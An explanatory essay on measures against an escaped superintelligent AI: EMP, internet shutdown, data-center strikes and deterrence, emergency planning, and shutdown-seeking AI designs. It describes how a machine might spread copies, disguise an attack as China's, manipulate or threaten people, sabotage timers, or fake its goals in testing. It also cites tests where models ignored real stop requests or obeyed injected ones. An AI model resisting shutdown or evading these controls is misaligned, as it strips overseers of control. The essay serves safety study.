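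The United States set off a real electromagnetic pulse in July 1962, when it exploded a 1.4-megaton weapon about 400 km above the Pacific in the Starfish Prime test. In Hawaii, some 1,450 km away, about 300 streetlights went out and burglar alarms rang, but most of the islands' electricity and telephones kept working. Hawaii was far from the strongest part of the pulse, and its equipment had no microchips. A treaty banned nuclear tests in space the following year, so no comparable test has been done on modern equipment.

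#### How many explosions it would take

One explosion can send a pulse over more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area receives less than half the peak field. Fields above three quarters of the peak cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of South Korea. Exploding the weapon higher spreads the pulse more widely but weakens it.

| Area to cover with a strong pulse | Explosions needed |
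| --- | --- |
| South Korea | About 1 |
| The contiguous United States | 50 to 100 |
| A tenth of the world's land | About 150 |
| All of the world's land | About 1,500 |

The United States has a stockpile of about 3,700 warheads, which is enough in number for even the last row. But covering a tenth of the land is enough only if the machine keeps nearly all its copies there. That might be true of a machine that needs large data centers, whose locations are mostly known. If a thousand copies were spread evenly over the world's land on ordinary computers, about 900 would be outside the area.

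The explosions also couldn't all happen at once. Each one ionises the air, and the air has to recover before another explosion can produce a full pulse. Nobody knows how long that takes. A machine that survived the first pulse would have that time to respond.

#### What would have to be true

Vermeer concludes that a pulse attack makes sense only on four assumptions:

1. The pulse does enough damage to the electronics the machine depends on.
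2. The United States has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them to the right places.
3. The attack hurts the machine more than it hurts people's efforts to survive.
4. Other nuclear powers don't respond with a nuclear attack of their own.

It is very uncertain whether the electromagnetic pulse would damage the computers, for the reasons already given. Where it didn't, it might still bring down the power grid, but large data centers have their own generators. Even if the computers are ruined, the machine's weights may survive on disk.

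Vermeer assumes that the United States could find enough weapons for a short list of targets, such as all of one country's data centers. A worldwide attack would be harder, and some weapons would fail. If 5% of 150 weapons failed, seven or eight areas, each the size of South Korea, would not receive a strong electromagnetic pulse.

The third assumption may be the hardest to satisfy. People would lose much of the computing, communications and electricity they would need to fight whatever was left of the machine. They would also lose water pumps, refrigeration and hospital equipment, and they can't survive for long without water, whereas weights on a disk need nothing. If the machine had shielded robots or good backups, the attack could leave it stronger relative to people than before.

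The fourth assumption concerns Russia and China, which would see a large number of American nuclear missiles taking off. Stanislav Petrov could doubt a warning of five missiles because there were so few, but an officer who saw 150 would not have that reason. The American government could explain its plans beforehand, but it would have to convince its rivals within days that it was about to cripple their infrastructure for their own good. A nuclear war could kill more people than the machine had killed by then.

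These assumptions also work against each other. More explosions would make the pulse more likely to reach the machine, but they would also use more weapons, do more harm to people and look more like the start of a war. Vermeer doubts that all four assumptions could hold at once, especially for a worldwide attack. If people know which data centers the machine is using, he thinks they would do better to cut the power.

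### Shutting down the internet

A machine that has spread uses the internet to make new copies of itself and to let the existing copies work together. Shutting down the internet would be an attempt to prevent both. A single government can shut it down within its own country fairly quickly. In January 2011 the Egyptian government told the country's internet providers to disconnect, and nearly all of them did within hours. Service stayed off for about five days, although some Egyptians got online through dial-up connections to providers abroad.

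A worldwide shutdown is much harder because the internet has no central switch. Many thousands of independent organisations run parts of it, and their equipment tries other routes when one fails. More than 600 undersea cables are in use or planned, and there are also satellites, connections within each country and the private networks of large companies. Vermeer considers disrupting the systems that direct traffic and physically disconnecting cables, either of which would require organisations in many countries to cooperate. He thinks nobody could physically disconnect the whole internet in the time available, and that a partial disconnection would probably slow traffic without stopping it.

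A shutdown would take away some things that matter more to people than to machines. Website names, for example, save people from remembering numerical addresses, but Vermeer points out that a clever machine might use the numbers directly.

Slowing the traffic would still make copying much harder. If the only connection left were a one-megabit-per-second satellite link, sending a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would take nearly five months instead of a few hours. But a thousand-word message would cross the same link in about a twentieth of a second. A shutdown could therefore almost stop the machine from spreading while its existing copies continued to plan together.

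#### Containing the machine without destroying it

Shutting down the internet doesn't harm the machine's existing copies. They can keep running on whatever computers they occupy, so people have to find and destroy them some other way. Vermeer adds that people would have to organise this search without the internet.

Whether the shutdown helps depends on how much it slows each side. The table shows three invented cases that start with ten copies. It uses the earlier model, in which each copy makes new ones at a rate *b* and people destroy each copy at a rate *d*.

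| Case | *b* per day | *d* per day | Chance that people eventually destroy every copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The internet stays on | 1 | 0.5 | About 0.1% |
| A shutdown slows copying by 80% and the search by 40% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 100% |
| A shutdown slows copying by 80% and the search by 90% | 0.2 | 0.05 | About 1 in a million |

A shutdown could make a failing search succeed or make it hopeless, depending largely on whether the searchers had printed instructions, and radios and telephones that worked without the internet. In all three cases, the model also leaves out stored copies that nobody is running.

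Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralising the threat, which must happen before people lift the containment. If they reconnect the internet while copies of the AI remain, they are back roughly where they started, and the AI may have learned from its first attempt. He thinks the only sure method is to leave at least some restrictions in place indefinitely, though replacing the network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence. He doubts that people would do either unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's survival.

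People would be under heavy pressure to reconnect early, because banks, emergency services, power companies and armed forces all rely on the internet, and every day of a shutdown would do more harm. A machine that stayed quiet for a few weeks might persuade people that it was gone.

### Strikes on data centers

Data centers are fairly easy to damage from the air. At the start of March 2026, during the war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third in Bahrain damaged its infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that these were apparently the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict.

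The guards and fences at such sites are meant to stop spies and saboteurs on foot, and cooling units and generators often stand in the open. Kahn quotes the analyst Sam Winter-Levy as saying that knocking out some of the chillers can take a whole site offline. That would only pause a machine, but it suggests that stopping a data center doesn't require a very large bomb.

The strikes also showed the value of distant backups. Amazon groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into zones that can take over from one another after a fire or a power cut. The attacks disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, and TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this made the standard recovery plans fail. Banking, payment and delivery services failed across the region. Customers had to make their own backups further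 away, and those who had done so still had their data. A machine with copies on several continents would likewise survive such an attack.

#### Before the machine has spread

A strike can achieve much more before the machine is finished. Training depends on a small number of large sites, but a copy of the finished model may need only a single server. A strike that could have stopped the project during training might therefore make no difference once the finished machine has escaped. Even a strike during training might only delay the project, since developers save partly trained weights and could continue on other chips.

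Most proposals for strikes are about this earlier period. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer who played the confined AI in the escape experiments, called in *TIME* magazine for an international ban on training the most advanced models. He wrote that countries that signed it should be willing to bomb a data center that broke the ban. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, the institute he co-founded, explains that the idea assumes other countries can recognise a certain level of progress and stop a project there, before anyone builds a machine smarter than people.

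In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect governments to sabotage each other's AI projects even without a treaty. A rival's superintelligence would threaten other countries whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it, so those countries would try to disable the project before it succeeded. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

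"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly severe measures. Governments would begin with spying and move on to secret sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, then strike them with missiles, and finally threaten targets that had nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They also think governments couldn't protect their projects by building underground, since this would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

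"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to deter governments from beginning the riskiest projects and to stop those that begin anyway. It doesn't present sabotage as a way to deal with a superintelligence that has already escaped, and it warns that "if we lose control, we cannot revert to a safer configuration".

#### What critics say

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that the threat is believable. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. This objection is very serious if the machine has already spread, because an attack would have to reach every copy. It is weaker if a project is still training a model, because the attackers might need to disable only the training site or its power supply.

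Mazarr also sees no obvious moment to attack. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so a government might start a war over an ambiguous piece of intelligence. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, has a clear line because everyone can tell when somebody has used a nuclear weapon, as Wildeford notes in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that countries can't observe each other's progress as reliably as the proposal requires.

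Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that governments do have a line to watch for, the point at which AIs begin to design the next generation of AIs without people. They add that a threat can work even if its limits are vague. For example, American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no country has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be.

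Much of the disagreement is about how long a government would have to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most forecasts allow months or years between that moment and superintelligence. One of their critics, David Abecassis, thinks it could take days or weeks. A government that needed 30 days to notice the change, confirm it and attack would have 11 months to spare if the process took a year, but would be more than two weeks late if it took two weeks. A late strike would hit the original site but miss any copies elsewhere.

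Mazarr proposes that countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects and make themselves less vulnerable, partly by hiding, dispersing and protecting AI equipment and adding backups. This might reduce the danger of war, but it would also make a machine running on that equipment harder to destroy. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to leave their data centers exposed, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defenses. A country can't easily protect its data centers from attack and still keep them easy to destroy, unless it installs its own means of destruction inside.

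### Whether governments could decide in time

A government would have to choose to use any of these measures, and the machine can spread while officials deliberate. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that RAND ran, beginning in spring 2025, to test how such a discussion might go. In each two-hour exercise, 11 to 14 people played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. The players included current and former officials as well as analysts.

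The players first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They didn't know who was responsible. A week later in the story, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and spread around the world, and were taking over factories.

The players' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they wanted to prepare for a possible conflict over Taiwan, but if they blamed an AI, they wanted China's help in closing down networks. They couldn't easily do both, so a superintelligent machine might gain time by making its attack look like China's. The week in the story would also let the machine spread. If it doubled its number of copies every day, it would have 128 times as many by the end of the week.

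Players in all four groups wanted to shut down the infected systems but judged the government poorly equipped to do so. They weren't sure which systems to disconnect or how to work with the companies that ran them. They also wanted a way to attack the AI, and suggested measures ranging from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They thought the United States had no adequate plan. Their low opinion of the government's readiness deserves some weight because some of them had held the kinds of jobs they were playing, though four short games can't predict what a real government would do.

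The players found a few measures that made sense no matter who was responsible, such as isolating data centers the attacker might have taken over. A government could prepare these measures in advance and use them before it knew who the attacker was.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a separate RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when an AI incident should set off an emergency response. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects the danger. Some governments have started to prepare. A Chinese national technical committee issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Such a guide would probably be more useful for a service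 that a known company runs than for a machine that nobody controls.

#### Letting a device decide

A simple device could act faster than a committee. Gruetzemacher compares automatic shutdowns for AI to the rules that stop trading on American stock exchanges when prices fall too fast. A drop of 7% in the main index halts trading for 15 minutes, and this happened four times in March 2020. Nobody has to decide whether the panic is justified, and a mistaken halt does little harm because trading soon starts again.

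He recommends devices of this kind mainly for accidents, such as AI systems that react to each other too quickly for people to follow. Against a machine that is actively resisting, he recommends increasingly severe steps, each kept in place until people confirm that the danger is over. The most severe would be to shut down power and other essential infrastructure over a wide area, which he expects would disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. He wants such a shutdown to require very strong evidence and approval at the highest level, though he accepts that strong evidence may not come quickly.

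He generally opposes automatic triggers for these extreme measures because of false alarms. If a device raised a false alarm once in a thousand years, and each one killed 100 million people, it would kill an average of 100,000 people a year. He might make an exception for a trigger with an extreme threshold, in case the machine had damaged people's ability to respond at all. Such a trigger would resemble the Soviet Perimeter system, in which duty officers still made the final decision.

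A device could safely decide by itself to pause a data center, but that does little to a machine with copies elsewhere. The drastic measures that might harm such a machine are the ones people would least want to leave to a device. Gruetzemacher proposes making these measures less harmful to people by storing food, securing supplies of medicine and providing backup power. Leaders would then be more willing to use them, and a machine considering an attack would have more reason to expect leaders to do so.

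If nearly every chip the machine could use stopped working without regular permission, people could shut the machine down by refusing to renew that permission, without first finding every copy. They would need a way to keep licensing hospitals and power companies while refusing the machine, which might be running on the same computers. The machine could also still run on older chips without this feature.

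## Devices the machine itself wants to set off

A superintelligent machine that wants to survive will use its intelligence against any timer, fuse or bomb its makers install. If it wanted to be shut down, it would try to set the device off, and might find a hidden switch, pick the lock and talk the guard into leaving so that it could press the switch. Several researchers have therefore suggested giving machines this goal.

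### How an ideal agent could want to die

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 paper by Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, describes mathematically when a machine would seek its own death. It concerns AIXI, an ideal agent that could learn to act well in any environment a computer could simulate. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could do its calculations, but researchers use it to study how very intelligent agents might behave.

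AIXI works in steps. At each step it takes an action and then perceives something, including a reward, which is a number that measures how well it is doing. It assigns a probability to everything it might perceive next. Ordinary probabilities add up to 1, but AIXI's can add up to less, because some of the programs it uses to predict the world may run forever without producing another observation. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the agent's estimate of the chance that it is about to die:

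chance of death = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of everything it might perceive next).

If the agent assigns a 60% chance to seeing a green light, a 30% chance to seeing a red one and no chance to anything else, it assigns the remaining 10% to dying, which here means receiving no further observations. The agent chooses each action in response to its latest observation, so without a new one it never acts again.

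The paper proves that such an agent behaves exactly as if death were a state that it could never leave and that gave it a reward of zero at every step. Nobody has to write that zero into the agent. Whether it wants to die then depends on whether living is worth more or less than zero. Suppose each step of delay makes a reward count 0.9 times as much. A constant reward of *r* per step, received forever, is worth

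*r* + 0.9*r* + 0.9²*r* + … = *r*/(1 − 0.9) = 10*r*.

With a reward of 0.5 per step, life is worth 5 and death is worth 0, so the agent avoids death. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, the agent gets −0.5 per step and life is worth −5, while death is still worth 0, so it seeks death. The same subtraction would not change the behavior of an agent that expects to live forever.

By the same arithmetic, this agent would be hard to employ. If hard work raised its reward from −0.5 to −0.1 per step, its life would still be worth −1, and it would still rather die. It would do useful work only while it had no way to die. Martin and colleagues see an advantage in this, since the agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, and nobody would have to specify a forbidden condition in advance. They call the idea tentative and warn that a death-seeking agent would itself be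 dangerous, and that giving it a fairly safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

Another of their results concerns agents that must learn how dangerous their surroundings are. An agent never observes its own death, so each risk it survives makes it more confident that it is safe. For example, an agent might start out thinking that a button is equally likely to do nothing or to have a 10% chance of killing it at each press. If it survives 20 presses, it will put the chance that the button can kill it at about 11%. A machine that wanted to die might therefore give up on a working but unreliable button and look for another method, so the device would need to work the first time.

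### An AI whose only goal is to be shut down

In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building machines whose only final goal is to be shut down. The makers of such a machine would put an obstacle between it and its off switch, which it could overcome by itself only if it developed a dangerous ability. They could then get useful work out of the machine by offering to shut it down in exchange for finishing a task.

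If the makers are worried about hacking, for example, they can lock the shutdown switch in a safe that opens only to someone who can break a code. The machine then has to earn its shutdown by working, unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and switches itself off. If the makers are worried about internet access, they can put the shutdown instructions on a website. If they are worried that a robot might escape from a locked room, they can put a clearly marked switch on the other side of the door.

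Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits, the first being that shutdown is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. The makers could define it as the machine's use of computing power falling below a set level, and could reward the machine in training whenever it pressed a shutdown button. But training can go wrong even with simple goals. When researchers wanted an AI to stack one toy brick on another, they rewarded it for the height of the second brick's underside, and it learned to turn the brick over instead of stacking it.

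The second benefit is that the machine has less reason to keep working after it has succeeded. A machine that wants to make at least a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, so it may go on counting them, making spares and acquiring resources to raise its confidence above 99.999%. A machine that wants to shut down can't do any of this once it has shut down. It is also unlikely to believe it has shut down when it hasn't, because it can tell from its own thinking that it is still running.

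The third benefit is that the goal acts as a tripwire. A conventional trigger has to detect a danger that the machine may be hiding. Here the machine reveals its new ability by using it to reach the switch. Its makers don't need to watch for the ability, but they must have anticipated it when they designed the obstacle.

### Whether it would manipulate people

In 2015 Nate Soares and his colleagues objected that a machine that wanted to be shut down would manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this is one example of the general problem of designing the obstacles correctly. They argue that a mistake would usually be safe, because the machine would end up switched off and its makers could try again. For example, if a machine meant to draw cute animals drew disturbing ones to get itself switched off, its makers could change its rewards in the next version.

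One proposed change is a slow shutdown for a machine that misbehaves. People would cut its computing power until it was almost off and could no longer manipulate anyone, then keep it that way for a while before shutting it down. If each day of delay makes shutdown worth 0.9 times as much to the machine, shutdown after a five-day job is worth 59% of an immediate shutdown, while shutdown after misbehaving and waiting 30 days is worth only 4%. The machine therefore does better to finish the job. This punishment is more believable than letting a dangerous machine run at full speed, but it works only if people notice the misbehaviour and still control the machine's hardware.

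When Goldstein and Robinson posted a draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI* on a forum in 2023, readers raised a more serious version of the objection. The quickest way for the machine to get itself shut down might be to do something terrible, such as killing thousands of people. Someone replied that any machine might make threats, and that people could promise to shut this one down as soon as it made a believable threat, which would lose them its work but avoid the harm.

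The first reader replied that threats are riskier for machines that don't want to be shut down. Suppose a machine threatens to blow up a building unless people give it money for a staple factory, and there is a 70% chance that they switch it off instead. A machine that wants to make staples would probably lose everything, while one that wants to be shut down would probably get what it wants, so it has much more reason to make the threat. Switching the machine off promptly also doesn't help if it does the damage without threatening first.

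The draft mentions another possible deterrent, in which the makers build two kinds of shutdown, one that the machine wants and one that it wants to avoid, and use the second if it misbehaves. This would give people a punishment they could carry out immediately, but it would also give the machine a reason to resist one of its off switches, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

Goldstein and Robinson accept that their approach may make machines less useful, and that some companies might then build more dangerous ones instead. They suggest using shutdown-seeking machines to test the development process, then building machines with ordinary goals for everyday work. They acknowledge that those later machines would lack the tripwire.

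### A safety valve with two barriers

Conitzer makes shutdown the machine's main goal. If the machine can't reach the switch, it pursues a useful second goal, such as helping the people who talk to it. He compares the arrangement to a safety valve. A boiler's valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and this machine is meant to shut itself down when it becomes too capable.

The machine runs inside two barriers, with a simple, fast off switch between them. The inner barrier is deliberately weak, so that a machine with any worrying ability can break through it. The makers build the outer barrier as strong as they can, but it can't be perfect because the machine still needs some connection to people, perhaps limited to text messages. A machine that breaks through the inner barrier should press the switch at once and never test the outer one.

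The inner barrier needs a way out for every dangerous ability. For web access, the makers could set up a public page that shuts the machine down the first time anyone visits it. Conitzer thinks this might also deal with manipulation, because a machine that can manipulate people could surely persuade someone to visit a web page. As another way out, the makers could add puzzles about what people are thinking, but these would have to be easier than manipulating a real person, or the machine might learn to manipulate people before it could solve them.

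The machine might waste all its time looking for a way out. Conitzer thinks its makers could make it give up soon. For this to work, the machine must place only a limited value on shutdown. If shutdown is worth 100 times as much to it as a day's useful work, for example, it should go back to work once a day of trying has less than a 1% chance of success. If it cared about useful work only as a tie-breaker, it would keep trying however small the chance.

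Conitzer sets out what would have to be true for the valve to guarantee safety. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level at which:

1. A machine can break through the inner barrier.
2. Developers test a machine at or above this level, but below the dangerous one, before they build anything stronger.
3. That machine immediately breaks out and presses the switch.
4. The developers then stop building stronger machines.

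If all four conditions hold, nobody ever builds a dangerous machine, because a weaker one will already have shut itself down and ended the project. The second condition is the most vulnerable to rapid progress. On a scale where the inner barrier fails at 60 and a machine becomes dangerous at 80, developers who move from a machine at 50 to one at 65 get a warning from the valve. If they move from 50 to 85, the first machine that can reach the switch can also break through the outer barrier, and safety depends entirely on which it chooses to do.

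Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and doesn't claim that they hold. He points out that developers could combine the valve with other safety methods, including ones that make the second goal safer. Even if the developers overlooked one dangerous ability, the machine might develop another first and shut itself down as a result. This is a good reason to study the valve, although it would only add a chance of safety, not guarantee it.

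### Harm on the way to the switch

A machine that wants to be shut down might blow up the world to achieve this, or spend years rearranging the world to make sure its plan worked. Conitzer wants it to shut down quickly and with as little effect on anything else as possible, but nobody knows how to state that precisely. A machine that cares only about pressing its shutdown button might disconnect the button and then press it over and over, while one that cares only about being off might use a bomb instead. Conitzer suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down.

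The machine might also disable humanity first, so that nobody could stop it from shutting down or switch it back on. Goldstein and Robinson reply that pressing the switch is more likely to succeed, because people might notice and prevent a plan to disable them. Whether they are right depends on what the machine wants. Suppose the switch works 99% of the time, a plan to disable humanity works 90% of the time, and people restart 40% of the machines that shut down. A machine that wants to be off at least once should press the switch. But if it wants to stay off forever, the switch gives it only a 59% chance, so the plan against humanity is better.

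A machine that wants only a temporary shutdown poses its own dangers. Goldstein and Robinson point out that if it had a second goal, it might set up defences before shutting down so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off. If training accidentally taught it to maximise the number of times it shut down, it would need to control the on switch as well, and might turn itself off and on indefinitely.

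### Copies and successors

A machine that runs as many copies and wants to shut itself down might not shut down all of them. If it counts only the copy that is thinking as itself, that copy can press the switch and be satisfied while the others keep running. If it counts every copy, it has a reason to find and destroy them all. This could greatly help people trying to destroy a machine that had spread, since it would know better than anyone where its copies were. But Goldstein and Robinson note that a machine that also counted similar systems as itself might try to destroy the whole world to be sure that none survived.

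A shutdown-seeking machine might also build other AIs, either to make sure that it stayed off or to help with the work that would earn its shutdown. Those AIs could have different goals. Goldstein and Robinson think that the machine would worry about losing control of its helpers, just as people worry about losing control of AI, and so would make them shutdown-seeking too. A forum reader objected that the machine needs to control its helpers only until people switch it off, and has no reason to care what they do afterward. The objection seems right for a machine that cares only about its own shutdown, so it is important that the barriers stop the machine from starting new programs elsewhere.

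Conitzer raises the possibility that many similar machines might want to be shut down. Each might reason that the others probably think the same way, so if it helps them, they will help it. It might then delay its own shutdown to act in the outside world on their behalf. He suggests that giving each machine a more exact goal, to shut down without help from other AIs, might prevent this. He accepts that such worries sound fanciful, but thinks people are likely to misjudge how a mind at or above the human level would reason.

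### Learning the wrong goal

The proposals all work only if developers can give a machine the goal they intend. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how training could produce nearly the opposite. If a machine's goal is to shut down, each step towards the switch is useful, but a machine that confuses this usefulness with the reward itself may come to value the steps for their own sake. It then has a reason to stay on and keep approaching the switch without ever pressing it.

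A machine may also have instructions that conflict with its shutdown goal. Conitzer gives the example of a machine trained earlier to complete every objective it received. It might delay shutting down until it had achieved its other objective as well as possible, even if that required major changes to the world. Goldstein and Robinson add that their method doesn't help much against a machine that pretends to have the right goal during testing, or against one whose goal later changes.

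Current models don't respond consistently to requests to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted such requests into records of partly finished software work and recorded how seven models responded. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request was genuine. Across 63,000 tests on three sets of tasks, they failed to comply between 0.8% and 3.6% of the time, depending on the set. The highest rate for a single model on one set was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine but carried on, giving finishing their work as the reason.

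When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Fable 5's failure rate on the same set of tasks rose from zero to 23%. They also hid false requests to stop in files that the models had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of the 32, although a well-designed model should have ignored them all. Nobody had trained these models to seek shutdown, so the tests don't show whether such training would work, but they show that a model's response to a stop request can vary greatly with the task and how the request arrives. A safety valve would need a far more stable goal, because a superintelligence that reached the switch and didn't press it could break through the outer barrier.

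### What people would do next

Even if the valve works perfectly, Conitzer fears that developers might restart the machine behind a stronger inner barrier. He thinks a restart might be reasonable if they first learned exactly how the machine got out and why that ability was harmless. But if competing companies skipped this step, each restart would narrow the gap between the ability needed to reach the switch and the ability needed to escape altogether. Eventually, the first machine to get through the inner barrier could get through the outer one too.

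The opposite danger is that the valve stays closed for years and people come to depend on the machine. It might then work out how to reach the switch, leaving hospitals or power companies without it. People could go back to an older model, unless the machine had reached the switch through something like a newly published discovery, which the older model could use too. Conitzer therefore prefers obstacles that a machine either overcomes immediately or never overcomes. Any shutdown would then probably happen during testing, before anyone relied on the machine.

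### The narrow ground between resisting and seeking shutdown

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems that suggest it is hard to build a useful machine that doesn't care whether it is shut down. Such a machine might seem safer because it would obey a shutdown order and would neither resist the order nor try to provoke it.

The first theorem concerns a machine that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. Suppose the chance that someone presses the button is 50% if the machine leaves it alone, 10% if it tries to prevent this and 90% if it tries to cause it. If staying on is worth 10 to the machine and shutting down is worth 9, the three choices are worth 9.5, 9.9 and 9.1 on average, so the machine tries to prevent the press. If the values are reversed, it tries to cause the press. Even the slightest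 preference is enough, because in this model the machine loses nothing by interfering. The theorem assumes that the machine makes consistent choices, thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't mind interfering with the button in itself.

The second theorem suggests that useful machines will usually have such a preference. Thornley imagines a machine that discovers facts and can have either a short life or a long one, with zero to five discoveries in either. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. To be useful, the machine should prefer more discoveries to fewer in lives of the same length. Suppose it has no preference between a short life with three discoveries and a long life with two. Since it prefers a long life with three discoveries to a long life with two, it must also prefer the long life with three to the short life with three. By this reasoning, it can lack a preference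 in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it will prefer either the long life or the short one.

The third theorem drops the assumption that interfering requires no sacrifice. A useful machine has to be patient enough to give up 50 discoveries today to make 101 tomorrow. But if it would otherwise be shut down before making tomorrow's discoveries, it would also give up today's 50 to prevent the shutdown. A machine that prefers shutdown will likewise make sacrifices to bring it about, and in both cases a more patient machine will give up more.

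These theorems help explain the appeal of shutdown-seeking AI. If designers can't keep a useful machine neutral about shutdown, they may do better to choose whether it seeks or resists it. But the theorems also support the worry about manipulation, since a patient machine that wants to be shut down may try hard to make people do it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks that the theorems leave out what a machine can learn from a request. An urgent request to stop is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so a machine that cares about the harm may want to shut down. He compares it to his dog, which drops something disgusting when he asks, even though it would like to eat it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who infers from the theorems alone that machines will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. However, his answer requires the machine to care about people or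 their wishes, and people want a bomb or a timer mainly in case the machine doesn't care about either.

#### Training a machine to be neutral

The second theorem assumes that the machine can rank every pair of outcomes, and one way around it is to drop that assumption. Thornley and his colleagues trained simple agents to compare only lives of the same length and to choose at random between different lengths. In small grid worlds, the agents collected nearly as many coins as each length of life allowed and showed little preference for longer lives.

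Thorstad objects that such an agent may give up a great deal. If the choice is between collecting one coin in a short life and 100 in a long one, an ordinary agent chooses the long life, while a neutral agent picks each length half the time and averages about 50 coins. The neutral agent would still choose the short life half the time if the long life offered 1,000 coins. This could be a serious drawback for a company that wanted a machine to finish long projects.

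Neutrality could still make a simple device more reliable. A neutral machine wouldn't press the switch for its makers, but it also wouldn't sabotage their timer to live longer. The timer would then mostly have to withstand accidents.

### A false belief as a trigger

In a 2010 forum proposal, the machine's makers would give it the false belief that putting five volts on a certain red wire would kill everyone by turning parts of their DNA into fluorine. The wire would actually set off an explosive or incendiary charge beside the machine's processors, so the machine would destroy itself if it ever decided to exterminate humanity and used the wire to do it.

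The design is attractive because its makers wouldn't have to define "harm" or "freedom". They would describe only a wire and some chemistry, and the machine would work out why killing everyone might be useful. But the belief would have to survive everything the machine learned. Suppose the machine began with odds of a million to one in favour of the belief, then made three independent observations, each 100 times more likely if the belief was false. The odds would fall to even. The proposal therefore sets the probability at exactly 1, since a reasoner that updates its beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability can never become less certain of something it already holds with complete certainty.

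Readers doubted that this would work on a capable machine. Such a machine would learn a great deal of physics and biology, none of which would fit the belief about the wire. It might suspect a design flaw, much as people have learned to recognise their own biases, or it might find the charge and remove it. It could also build a copy of itself without the false belief. Developers could set a belief's probability to 1 only in a machine that stores its beliefs as separate numbers. Present-day models don't, so their developers couldn't be sure they had made one false belief permanent without changing anything else.

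If the belief did survive, it could make even a well-meaning machine behave badly. The machine might devote enormous resources to guarding the wire, because it would believe that one stray voltage would kill everyone. A curious machine might never stop trying to reconcile its belief about the wire with the rest of physics. The trap would also fail to catch many dangerous machines. A machine that wanted to kill everyone except one person wouldn't use the wire, and neither would one that killed people only as a side effect of building something else.

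Conitzer tells the machine where the switch is and what it does, so his valve doesn't depend on a false belief, which would become harder to maintain as the machine became more capable. If the machine really wants to be shut down, greater capability should make it better at reaching the switch, but it is difficult to make sure that the wish is real.

### Whether these are simple devices

The off switch in Conitzer's safety valve could be as simple as the contact in a timer. But the superintelligent machine triggers it, using its own judgement about how to get what it wants, which is far from a fixed response to a fixed condition. A timer goes off when the engineer who wound it decided it should.

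The valve is a poor substitute for a simple device because it works only if developers give the machine at least one goal correctly. One reason to put a timer in the basement is that they may fail to give the machine safe goals. Shutdown may be easier to teach than human flourishing, but developers would still be relying on the kind of training whose failure they wanted to guard against.

Like a power cut, the switch would only pause the machine unless it also erased the key to the encrypted weights. Pressing it by mistake would then do as much harm as a bomb set off by a false alarm.

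Makers could install both a valve and a timer. If the valve fails 20% of the time and the timer fails 30% of the time, both would fail 6% of the time if their failures were independent. They probably wouldn't be. A machine that ignores the valve because it has learned to value staying on is also especially likely to sabotage the timer. If the timer fails 90% of the time against such machines, both devices fail 18% of the time, hardly better than the 20% for the valve alone.
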